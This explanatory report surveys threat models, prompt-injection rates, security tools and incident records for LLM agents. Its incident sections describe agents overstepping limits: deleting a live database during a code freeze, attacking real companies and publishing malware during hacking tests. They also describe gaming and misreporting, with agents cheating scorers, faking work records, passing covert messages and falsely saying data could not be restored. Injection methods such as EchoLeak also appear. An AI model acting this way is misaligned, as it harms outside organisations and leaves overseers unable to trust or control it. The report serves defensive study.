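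In most scenarios, an attack had to make the model do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. In one, an assistant checks the user's email for urgent messages. Hidden text in a marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

The rates could be too high or too low for a real OpenClaw installation. They could be too high because the competitors saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while Dziemian and colleagues point out that real attackers usually know less. They could be too low because those scenarios didn't count attacks that worked but left a trace in the reply, even though a private file is still exposed if the agent admits to posting it.

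OpenClaw notes the concealment requirement, but it lists the figures under direct prompt injection, whereas the competition tested only indirect injection. It also describes the rate for recommended models as applying to "organic attacks". That term is odd because the participants were competing for a share of $40,000 and got immediate feedback on each attempt.

OpenClaw cites no source for its figure of more than 80%. The figure resembles the result by Nasr and others on adaptive attacks, though their threshold was 90%. The high and low figures don't necessarily conflict, because 0.5% is a rate per attempt. By the same arithmetic as for the shop's hostile emails, an attacker with that rate would need about 320 independent attempts to have an 80% chance of at least one success, while an attacker targeting Gemini 2.5 Pro would need 19.

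Tests of OpenClaw itself gave much higher rates. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time when OpenClaw ran on Claude Opus 4.6, 59.1% on GPT-5.4 and 65.0% on GPT-5.2. The attacks' goals included sending privileged emails to the wrong person and hiding a judge's conflict of interest, so the results seem to apply to legal work. The tasks and attacks differed from those in the competition, so the gap between 0.5% and 12.5% doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 is 25 times easier to steer than Opus 4.5. But the 0.5% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often an OpenClaw agent will obey a hidden instruction either.

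### Which vendors count prompt injection as a vulnerability?

Many companies that don't publish a threat model have a disclosure policy, which tells outside researchers how to report flaws and which ones the company will accept. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 companies whose products depend heavily on AI. Of these, 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

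| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Very few companies mentioned prompt injection, but those that did usually accepted it as a vulnerability. Even if each of the ten acceptances came from a different company, fewer than 4% of the sample explicitly did so. Others may accept it under general rules. The policy for the code editor Cursor, for example, didn't mention AI vulnerabilities, but its developer had fixed a flaw that let an injected prompt run arbitrary code.

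Piao and colleagues also collected companies' reasons for excluding AI problems, though not for prompt injection specifically. Eight companies wanted evidence of real impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model. Five said the problems couldn't be reproduced reliably, four considered the risk low, and two, including OpenAI, argued that they couldn't patch the problems directly.

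Companies were most willing to accept a problem as a vulnerability when it was defined by its result. Every policy that mentioned access to data accepted it, but policies were divided on prompt injection, which is one way of getting that access. OpenClaw applies the same rule, ignoring an injection unless the attack also bypasses a control. This is reasonable if the product has controls that the attack would need to bypass. But if the model already has permission to read the data and send it elsewhere, an injection can make it do both without bypassing any control.

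Spira, Cohen and colleagues provide a more direct comparison in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026). They found a way to get several agents to follow an outsider's instructions, reported it to the organisations involved, and printed ten replies.

| Organisation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Google | Filed a bug with the product team, which will decide whether to fix it |
| Cline (coding agent) | Will consider warnings or guardrails |
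| ClawHub (OpenClaw's add-on marketplace) | Agrees there is a risk and is evaluating several defences |
| GitHub | Not a flaw in GitHub; the risk comes from models and agents |
| Cursor | Ineligible for a reward, because its programme excludes prompt injection |
| OpenAI | What models read and write is out of scope unless it has a further, verifiable effect on a covered service |
| Anthropic | Excludes this kind of model behaviour, and the agents are other companies' products; referred the researchers to a separate address |
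| xAI | Model issues are out of scope; referred the researchers to its safety team |
| OpenClaw | Out of scope, because the attack depends on a trusted operator's action and crosses no boundary |
| NanoClaw (personal assistant) | Not a vulnerability, because the damage stays inside the agent's isolated container |

Three organisations took up the problem or said they might, and seven declined it or referred the researchers elsewhere. Most of the seven replies make sense individually, since GitHub can't control somebody else's agent and Anthropic doesn't build Cursor. But GitHub held the agents responsible, Anthropic pointed out that the agents belonged to other companies, and OpenClaw attributed the action to its operator. When Spira and colleagues published, they had received no reply from a separate Anthropic address and only an acknowledgement from xAI's safety team.

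### Is "out of scope" a warning or a transfer of risk?

A developer who excludes prompt injection from a threat model may be honestly acknowledging that models can be steered and that a bug report won't change this. The developer may also be leaving users with the risk while keeping the benefits of a more convenient product.

One good argument for the honest reading is that maintainers use bug reports to find things they can repair. If every model eventually obeys some hidden instruction, a thousand reports of successful injections may all describe one weakness that the application's developer can't fix. Sorting them takes up maintainers' already limited time. OpenClaw complains about the volume of findings from automated scanners and gives low priority to reports without a demonstrated impact and a suggested remedy.

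That argument justifies closing the reports, but not giving the agent broad access by default. A developer who really assumes that the model will be steered should build limits that still hold when it is, and turn them on by default, both of which can be checked.

Magpie mostly passes. Its approval prompts and guards are outside the model, and its maintainers treat a bypass as a bug and don't support changing data with the prompts off. They give the operator a lot of responsibility, because the operator has to read every proposed change. But the operator is a software maintainer who already reviews changes as part of the job.

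NanoClaw passes in part. According to its reply, each agent runs in a container that separates it from the computer and from other agents, so the limit doesn't depend on the model. According to the same reply, though, anyone who gets access to an agent can take all the data it holds. If somebody uses the assistant to manage private correspondence, that data may be most of what they wanted to protect.

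OpenClaw does worst, at least under the defaults described in its trust model. Its developers tell operators to assume that the model can be manipulated, then let it run commands on the operator's machine without approval. They are open about this, but the operator still bears the risk. They could fairly object that people install a personal agent to avoid constant questions, and that people who see too many approval prompts stop reading them. That objection is weaker against a sandbox, which limits the damage without prompting anyone. The developers offer sandboxing and recommend it to anyone who needs a strong boundary, but operators have to know that they need one, and Eykholt and colleagues found OpenClaw's permission rules hard to understand.

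The other vendors' replies are inconclusive. Cursor excludes prompt injection from its rewards but has fixed at least one serious flaw that an injection could exploit, so a vendor that won't pay for a report may still fix the problem.

### How representative are these documents?

One writer on open-source software has collected about 500 repositories that contain some kind of threat-model file. That is a tiny share of public repositories, and the collection isn't limited to projects that use a language model. The writer probably missed some files, because they have many different names and some are deep in a project's documentation. But most open-source projects probably don't have one, since almost none of the developers Kaur and colleagues interviewed used an established method to find threats.

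The projects that do publish may also think about security more than most. Magpie was built partly to handle vulnerability reports, and its maintainers followed a published template for threat models. OpenClaw became famous within weeks and received hundreds of reports, so its developers had a strong reason to write down what they would reject. The writer with the collection expects most maintainers to start with a list of exclusions and work out the threat model behind it later, because bad reports are the immediate problem. If so, many of these files were written to answer bug reporters and are less reliable as a record of all the developers' concerns.

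Magpie and OpenClaw also both run on users' own computers, so the person who instructs the agent usually bears the consequences. The online shop's assistant takes requests from strangers, whom the shop can't treat as trusted operators. Businesses like the shop are largely missing from this evidence because they rarely publish threat models, and Piao and colleagues excluded companies that merely add an AI chatbot to their website.

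## Which security tools do developers adopt?

Even when developers publish no threat model, the open-source security tools they install leave public traces, such as download counts and files on GitHub. Some of these tools attack a model before release to find its weaknesses. Others screen the text going into and out of the model, or limit what an agent can do.

### Testing before release

Garak is a free scanner that tries to make an application built on a language model fail. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 "probes", each of which looks for a particular weakness, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. The shop's developer could use it as follows:

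1. Connect garak to the whole assistant, including its filters and tools, with a test account in place of the real payment account.
2. Choose the probes. One group disguises hostile instructions by encoding them, and another checks whether the model invents software packages that don't exist.
3. Start the scan. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt, since replies can vary between runs.
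4. Let garak's detectors check every reply for the failure that the probe was trying to cause.
5. Read the score, such as 840 acceptable replies out of 840.

At five replies per prompt, a score of 840 out of 840 covers 168 prompts. Even if all the replies are independent, the true failure rate could still be about 0.36%, or three to four of every 1,000 hostile emails. The detectors check replies, so they might miss an assistant that issued a refund and then wrote something harmless, and the developer should check the test account as well.

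The score applies only to the model that garak tested. In an old example from NVIDIA, ChatGPT was much more susceptible to encoded instructions than an earlier GPT-3 model, probably because it was better at decoding them. So the shop should repeat the scan whenever its supplier changes the model.

Microsoft's *PyRIT* has a similar purpose. The company's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, builds it with outside contributors. PyRIT adds human-led tests and attacks that adapt over several messages. Promptfoo is another open-source tool of this kind.

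Garak mostly tests whether an outsider can steer the model, though it also looks for some mistakes, such as made-up facts. It would expose a tampered model only if one of its test prompts happened to contain the hidden trigger. A misaligned model that recognised the test could behave well until it was over.

### Screening text

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets a developer put a sequence of checks, or guardrails, around the model. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists input moderation, output moderation and execution checks, which the developer writes in a dedicated language.

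In the shop, input moderation would check each email first and could reject one that seemed to contain instructions for the assistant. If the email passed, the assistant would read it and might ask to issue a refund. An execution check could inspect that request. Output moderation would then screen the reply, perhaps for somebody else's address, before it reached the customer.

LLM Guard, from the security company Protect AI, screens for prompt injection, harmful language and leaked data, according to pepy.tech's *llm-guard* page. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a jailbreak detector, a scanner for insecure code and a check that the agent is following its stated goal.

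These tools are mainly useful against steering. They can also catch mistakes that are visible in the text, such as a reply containing a stranger's address. But they may not catch an assistant refunding a sofa when the customer asked about a kettle, because the email and the reply may both look normal. A tampered or misaligned model could also do harm through text that looks normal.

### Limiting actions

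Unlike a sandbox, which isolates the whole agent, a policy engine decides on each action separately. Grith is a detailed example.

A program must send the operating system a request, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to the internet. Grith intercepts many of these calls and holds each one while 18 filters score it. It bases its decision on the combined score, so no single filter can block or allow a call.

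Suppose a webpage contains instructions for a coding agent to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an attacker. Grith scores the read and records that the agent has touched a sensitive file. When the agent then tries to connect to the attacker's server, the filters take the earlier read into account. Grith's *The threat model* states the principle that "The agent does not get to say whether an action is safe." The filters don't take the prompt as input or call a model, so persuasive text can't change the score.

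The same document, updated in August 2026, lists five "attackers", though two of them involve no attacker:

- text that injects instructions;
- a malicious software package;
- a bug in an agent that has permission to act without asking;
- a compromised model, for example one with altered weights or a hostile provider;
- a confused agent that misreads its instructions.

The list therefore includes steered, mistaken and tampered models. Grith's developers add that in all five cases the agent "is not in a position to know" that it is doing something wrong. A misaligned model might know, but it would still need system calls to do damage, and the filters would score them the same way. However, the developers acknowledge that a long series of individually harmless calls can add up to a leak. A misaligned model could plan such a series on purpose.

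Grith also mainly checks which files and network addresses an agent accesses, not the content it reads, writes or sends. It could detect the shop's assistant connecting to the payment company, but probably couldn't distinguish a $40 refund from a $4,000 one.

Toyoda and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off. A gateway, which sits between an agent and its tools, can read a whole request, but it misses anything that takes another route, such as a network connection the agent's own code opens directly. Monitoring in the operating system detects nearly every action but can't read its content. The shop could enforce its $50 ceiling at a gateway, because a gateway can read the amount in each request it receives.

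Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit includes a gateway of this kind. It checks each tool call against written rules before it runs, and can require a person's approval. The *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* applies STRIDE to the product and covers prompt injection, agents that exceed their permissions, impersonation and supply-chain attacks. It also has an entry for "rogue behavior". The toolkit can respond to this by blocking the action, lowering the agent's trust score or shutting the agent down. The entry lists no causes for the behavior, and none of these responses depends on the cause.

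The toolkit protects an application only if somebody configures it, because it allows every action when no rules are loaded. A rule that refers to a tool by name also fails if the developer registered the tool under a different name. Microsoft warns that a developer who imports the toolkit without writing rules may wrongly believe it is controlling the agent.

### Does any of these tools claim to detect a misaligned model?

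LlamaFirewall's alignment check comes closest, because it compares an assistant's actions with its stated goal. If the shop's assistant was handling a complaint about a kettle and started exporting the customer database, the check could flag the mismatch. The mismatch alone wouldn't show whether the assistant was steered, mistaken, tampered with or misaligned. The check would also have little to flag if a misaligned assistant stayed on task but approved too many refunds to win good ratings.

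In any case, few developers seem to use LlamaFirewall. PyPI Stats' *llamafirewall* page showed 6,256 downloads in a month in May 2026.

The better-known tools have narrower descriptions. NVIDIA's example probes test for jailbreaks, injection, leaks, harmful content and false statements, but not for hidden aims. LLM Guard's description covers only text and data. Microsoft mentions detecting "anomalous behavior", which would probably catch a misaligned agent only if its behaviour changed.

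### How many developers use them?

Most of these tools are Python packages, which developers usually download from the public index PyPI. The table compares four of them with LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The figures come from pages on individual packages, including *nemoguardrails* and *langgraph* on pepy.tech and *pyrit* on DepScope.

| Package | Purpose | Downloads in about a month | Date (2026) | Source |
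|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Building agents | 61,354,736 | November | pepy.tech |
| NeMo Guardrails | Screening text | 479,164 | December | pepy.tech |
| LLM Guard | Screening text | 266,751 | June | pepy.tech |
| PyRIT | Testing | About 68,000 (from 15,813 in a week) | About April | DepScope |
| LlamaFirewall | Screening text and code | 6,256 | May | PyPI Stats |

LangGraph had 128 times as many downloads as NeMo Guardrails. This ratio is rough, because an earlier copy of pepy.tech's *langgraph* page, from some time after 21 September, showed 43.5 million downloads in 30 days, which would make the ratio 91.

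GitHub stars, which users click to bookmark a project, show a similar gap. Garak had about 10,000 stars on Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak* page. Among the agent projects in *AgentStripes* (2026), SWE-agent had 20,524 in October and hermes-agent had 252,731. A star shows interest in a project, but the user may never have installed it.

Download counts are closer to actual use, but they include automatic installations, which may be most of the total. Many teams have servers that reinstall every package each time somebody changes the code, and the pepy.tech counts include these downloads. A team that did this 50 times a day would generate 1,500 downloads a month for a single application, so about 320 such teams could account for every download of NeMo Guardrails.

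Some organisations also keep their own copies of PyPI, called mirrors, which fetch new releases automatically. PyPI Stats notes that downloads from mirrors jump on the day of a release. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* lists scripts and deliberate inflation as further reasons to distrust download counts. It adds that the counts can also be too low, because a computer that has kept an earlier download doesn't need to fetch the package again.

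Automatic downloads can accumulate quickly. In 2026, somebody published tampered versions of litellm, a library that connects applications to language models. The versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and PyPI (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads of them in that time. That is about 13 a second, so machines probably made most of them.

LLM Guard's figures are particularly hard to interpret. Cloudsmith's *llm-guard* page lists 59,827 weekly downloads but only three other projects that depend on the package. The real number of users is surely higher, because such counts usually leave out private applications like the shop's. But the latest release was more than a year old in June 2026, so many of the downloads may come from old systems reinstalling it. A filter that isn't updated is also a poor defence against attackers who keep changing their wording.

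These errors affect LangGraph too, so it is probably still true that far more developers install agent frameworks than separate security packages. The share of agents with some protection could be higher than one in 128, because some developers use guardrails that their cloud provider runs, such as those Toyoda and colleagues describe in Microsoft Foundry. Others write their own limits, such as a cap on refunds, which takes only a few lines of code.

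Searching for configuration files would give better evidence. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 10,008 GitHub repositories and found 6,145 files that configure AI agents. Researchers could search for guardrail settings in the same way, but they would miss private applications.

### What agent projects build for themselves

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed the code, settings, tests and documentation of 157 open-source agents, each with at least 100 stars in May 2026. In 148 of them, the model could trigger commands on the host computer. The table shows how many of those 148 had each kind of limit.

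| Limit | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or authorisation before sensitive actions | 137 | 93% |
| Sandbox or other isolation | 103 | 70% |
| Rules about permitted actions | 98 | 66% |

Limits on actions are common in popular agents, though few developers seem to install a separate security package. Dai and colleagues recorded whether a limit was present but did not test whether it worked. They also found that projects often apply limits unevenly. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, can act through a command line, files, a browser and outside tools, so a check on one route may not cover the others.

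Of the 157 projects, 137 (87%) had ordinary software tests, and 95 (61%) tested security or safety limits, for example by confirming that a blocked website stays blocked. Only 8 (5%) had tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks.

The 5% figure may be too low. Dai and colleagues also had a broader category for evaluations, benchmarks and tests resembling red-teaming, which included 78 projects (50%). And a developer who ran garak by hand might leave no trace in the repository. Even so, 5% is surprisingly low for the threat that OWASP has ranked first in every edition of its list.

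### Letting agents act without approval

An approval step protects people only if they leave it on. Many coding agents offer an "auto-approve" setting, which lets the agent edit files or run commands without asking each time. In 123 of the 157 projects (78%), Dai and colleagues identified a possible way for an action that needs approval in one mode to run without approval in another, such as an automatic mode. They present these as places to check, not as confirmed flaws.

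Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Attack*, asked users of AI coding tools about the auto-approve setting. They recruited engineers, researchers and students through professional networks and public forums. Of the respondents, 64 used auto-approve. That is either 52% or 57% of the sample, because the paper gives the sample size as 124 in one place and 112 in another.

Of those 64 people, 49 (77%) understood the risks of letting an agent act alone. Yet 44 of the 49 said they would or might keep using auto-approve, often because it was efficient and convenient. Liu and colleagues see a critical gap between what developers know and what they do.

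Knowing the risk may still affect whether developers use auto-approve. The 49 had already chosen to use it, so it isn't surprising that most would continue. Anyone who learned about the risk and turned the setting off would be among the non-users, and the paper reports awareness only for users.

Of the 112 people in the sample, 48 did not use auto-approve. If all 48 knew the risk, 49 of the 97 people who knew it used auto-approve (51%), compared with all 15 who didn't know, which would suggest that awareness puts many people off. If only 37 of the 48 knew, the share using auto-approve would be about 57% in both groups, and awareness would seem to make no difference. Combining "yes" and "maybe" answers also makes some users seem more committed than they were.

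Claude Code's users already approve nearly all permission requests, so turning on auto-approve may not reduce safety much. But the few requests they refuse may include the most dangerous ones, so a sandbox would matter more if nobody were reviewing requests.

Of the 148 projects in which the model could run commands, 45 had no visible sandbox and 11 had no visible approval step, so at least 34 had an approval step but no visible sandbox. If a user of one of those 34 turns on auto-approve, the only limits left may be the project's rules about permitted actions, if it has any.

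## What do incident reports show?

Public reports of harm involving a language model are usually much clearer about which limit was missing than about why the model acted as it did. Three well-known cases from 2025 involved products that customers were already using, and each had a different cause. In 2026, models from four AI companies broke into other organisations' systems during laboratory tests rather than in customers' applications.

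### Failures in products

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the standard example of an attacker steering a model. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security showed that an outsider could email an employee hidden instructions, which Copilot might read later while answering an unrelated question. Copilot would then put confidential data into a web address that sent it to the attacker, without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

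Microsoft had evidently anticipated such an attack, because Copilot had a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on outside links. The researchers got past both. Microsoft therefore also needed to assume in its threat model that the filter would fail, and to check that none of the approved web addresses could pass data on to somebody else. SecurityWeek reports that Google confirmed and mitigated a similar flaw found by the security firm Noma, and that security companies regularly demonstrate such attacks on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

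The Amazon case of July 2025 was a supply-chain attack. An attacker got a malicious change into the public code of Amazon's Q Developer extension, which adds a coding agent to a popular editor, and Amazon shipped the change in an official release. It was meant to start the agent with its approval prompts switched off and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The change contained an error, and Amazon said it never ran successfully.

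The attack used the model without altering its weights. The instruction came with the product itself rather than from an email or webpage, so a filter for outside text wouldn't catch it. Amazon had to treat the prompts it ships as code, and list in its threat model every person and automated account that could change them. Customers could have protected themselves by giving the agent cloud credentials that don't allow it to delete anything important.

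In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database without any attacker being involved. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the agent and had declared a code freeze, which meant that it was to change nothing. The deleted data included records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Sotiropoulos's account of an invented maintenance task suggests that the deletion was a mistake, but the false statement could have been a lie.

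Replit's threat model didn't include the possibility that the agent would ignore a freeze, which existed only as an instruction to the model. The threat model didn't need to settle why the agent might do so. Replit's chief executive promised to keep development databases separate from live ones automatically, which limits the agent whatever its reasons.

Limiting an agent's tools doesn't prevent every mistake. At Meta, an engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that an employee had posted on an internal forum. *Meta rogue ai agent security incident* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that the agent's inaccurate advice led to employees having unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said that no user data was mishandled. The harm apparently came through a person who trusted the advice, so Meta's threat model needed to include that person, and perhaps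 a second reviewer for any change to access rights.

### Ordinary flaws in software with a model in it

Most recorded flaws in this kind of software are less exotic. GitHub's security advisories each describe a flaw in an open-source package and list the affected versions. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm" and "openai", and found 295. Of these, 226 concerned packages built around a language model, and 34 concerned general tools that developers often use with one, such as vector databases. The other 35 had little to do with language models.

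Advisories carry labels from CWE, a standard catalogue of programming weaknesses. The most common labels in the 295 advisories were for code injection, command injection and unsafe loading of stored data, all much older than language models. Shifat and colleagues found no new type of weakness and conclude that most of the advisories fit established types, though they give no single percentage.

Two of the researchers then read a random 100 of the 260 relevant advisories and sorted them using OWASP's 2025 list. An advisory could go into several categories.

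| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage, misinformation | 0 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of ordinary flaws. Three of the categories depend on what the model does: prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. Ten advisories combined prompt injection with output handling, ten combined it with excessive agency, eight combined output handling with excessive agency, and seven had all three. The number with at least one of them is therefore

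18 + 12 + 20 − 10 − 10 − 8 + 7 = 29

The other 71 were mostly ordinary software flaws, such as a service that doesn't require a password. Even the 29 usually had an underlying ordinary flaw, such as a program that passes the model's text to a command line without checking it. The large supply-chain category includes accidental bugs in third-party components, so its size doesn't mean that tampering was common.

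So a threat model that covered only the model would miss most of what these advisories describe. But advisories can't be used to measure how often models themselves go wrong. They describe code defects that a new version can fix, so Replit's deletion of a database wouldn't obviously belong among them. The absence of misinformation from the sample probably reflects what advisories cover more than how models behave. An advisory also records a flaw that somebody could exploit, whether or not anyone did.

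### Models that left their tests

The 2026 intrusions all happened while companies were measuring how well their models could hack. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve secret text, called a flag. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking.

| Company | Outside systems entered | How the models got online | Company's verdict on the behaviour |
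|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, and a customer's application on the cloud service Modal | Agents exploited unknown flaws in a service they could reach | Misaligned |
| Anthropic | Several organisations, in four incidents | A misconfigured test environment | Misaligned |
| Meta | One company | A misconfigured test environment | None yet in August, when it promised a retrospective |
| Google | Three companies | Internet access left on by accident | Not misaligned |

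OpenAI's case was by far the largest. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company had not planned to release. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents rarely gave up on the 198 unsolved tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks discussed during the incident.

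OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they shared a service that supplied software packages. Some agents found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

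Most of the agents had already obtained the flag by cheating. They expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it, and many kept attacking Hugging Face to try to get past that check. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

A threat model for these tests had to treat the package service as a trust boundary, since every agent could write to it and it could reach the internet. It also had to specify who would act on a warning. One OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the service's outage in early July didn't know about the board. The repair happened to erase the board, and agents had built another by 8 July. OpenAI had monitors that checked models' reasoning for signs of trouble but didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have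 alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

The other companies made a simpler error. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online. In one exercise, the invented target company shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company in four separate runs. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports the same coincidence of names in Google's tests. Anyone writing a threat model for such an exercise needed to list "the machine is offline" and "the target is fictional" as assumptions, and then test them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) lists live monitoring and careful checks of every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

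All eight incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google involved the same outside testing company, Irregular. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues caused the incidents at Google and other laboratories. The eight incidents therefore look more like one failure that went unnoticed for months than failures of eight separate safeguards.

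The tests are also weak evidence of how often a customer's application would behave this way. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. But a developer who writes new instructions and tools for a rented model can't assume the reduction OpenAI found, because the conditions that produced it have changed.

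### Were the models misaligned?

In July, Anthropic called its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models' written reasoning mostly described the systems they attacked as part of a simulation, and the investigators largely took this at face value. By September, the company had changed its mind. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

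The change came from experiments and a closer reading of the logs. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it. The investigators showed fresh copies of the same model each result it had received during the incident, without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1% of its actions.

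The investigators also replayed runs from points before the harmful act, changing what the model had just seen. When they added signs that the target was real, the model more often wrote that it might be real, but it attacked about as often as before. An explicit statement that a machine was on the public internet stopped the original plan. Even then, in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

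These results count against the July explanation that the model made an honest mistake, because such mistakes should become less common as the evidence against them gets stronger. The results don't show that the model was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that it knew its reasoning was misleading. If misalignment means pursuing aims that nobody intended, this is a borderline case. The model was still trying to finish the exercise it had been given, so it would be nearly as accurate to call its behavior overzealous.

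In one experiment directly useful to application developers, the investigators added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then counted how often Mythos 5 stopped.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
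| No reminder | 0% |

Replit's code freeze was the same kind of instruction. The percentages come from one model during an attack, so we can't use them to predict what a coding agent would do, but they are a good reason not to rely on a rule the model read an hour ago.

Google's conclusion rests on less published evidence. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider its model's behaviour misaligned. The model stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies. Google may be right, but a model that stops once may have done so by chance. One of Anthropic's models also stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most runs when investigators replayed the incident.

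Accidental internet access doesn't explain every case either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

The case for misalignment is strongest at OpenAI, where some agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These were all small trials. The agents were mainly trying to fool the scorer rather than hide from the security team, but a record that fools the scorer may also fool the security team.

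Some of the agents were also influenced by other agents. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others read the same board and refused to take part. A threat model with a single entry for "the model" would miss that copies of one model behaved differently and influenced each other.

### Reading intent from a log

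Investigators with far more access than any application developer still disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. The accounts overlap, and both describe cheating on a test, but they differ on what the agents expected to find.

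METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. METR reports that these assistants made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts, and could have been deceptive without anyone noticing. OpenAI also set the date range for the investigation and could redact non-public information. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

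A model's explanations can mislead automatic reviewers too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's claim that its targets were not real. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

An application developer can copy the replay method on a small scale. Suppose the online shop's assistant refunds a kettle that the customer never bought, and the customer's email contains an odd sentence. In a test system, the developer could run the same model 100 times on the full email and 100 times with that sentence removed. If the number of wrong refunds falls from 60 to 1, the sentence probably caused them, and the assistant was steered. If it stays near 60, the cause is something else, and the test can't show whether it was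 a mistake or a misaligned aim. The method works only while the supplier still offers the same version of the model.

### Incidents nobody reports

Many incidents probably never become public because nobody notices them. When Anthropic first published its findings, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs but missed an incident from January, which it found in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad. Google confirmed its May incidents in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them.

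A victim who does notice may misjudge the cause. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent system". Four days later, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. If OpenAI hadn't come forward, the obvious guess would have been that a criminal had sent the agents.

Public databases also add errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries, which has at least three entries on a single incident in Meta's testing. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model altered another company's systems, and classes this as harm to property. OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children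 and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combines the incident with an unrelated court order about children's mental health.

The monitor also includes flaws that researchers found and Google repaired, as in OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025). A count of its entries would therefore include one event three times and give a repaired flaw the same weight as a break-in. OWASP's incident ranking could have similar problems because it drew partly on a database of AI harms.

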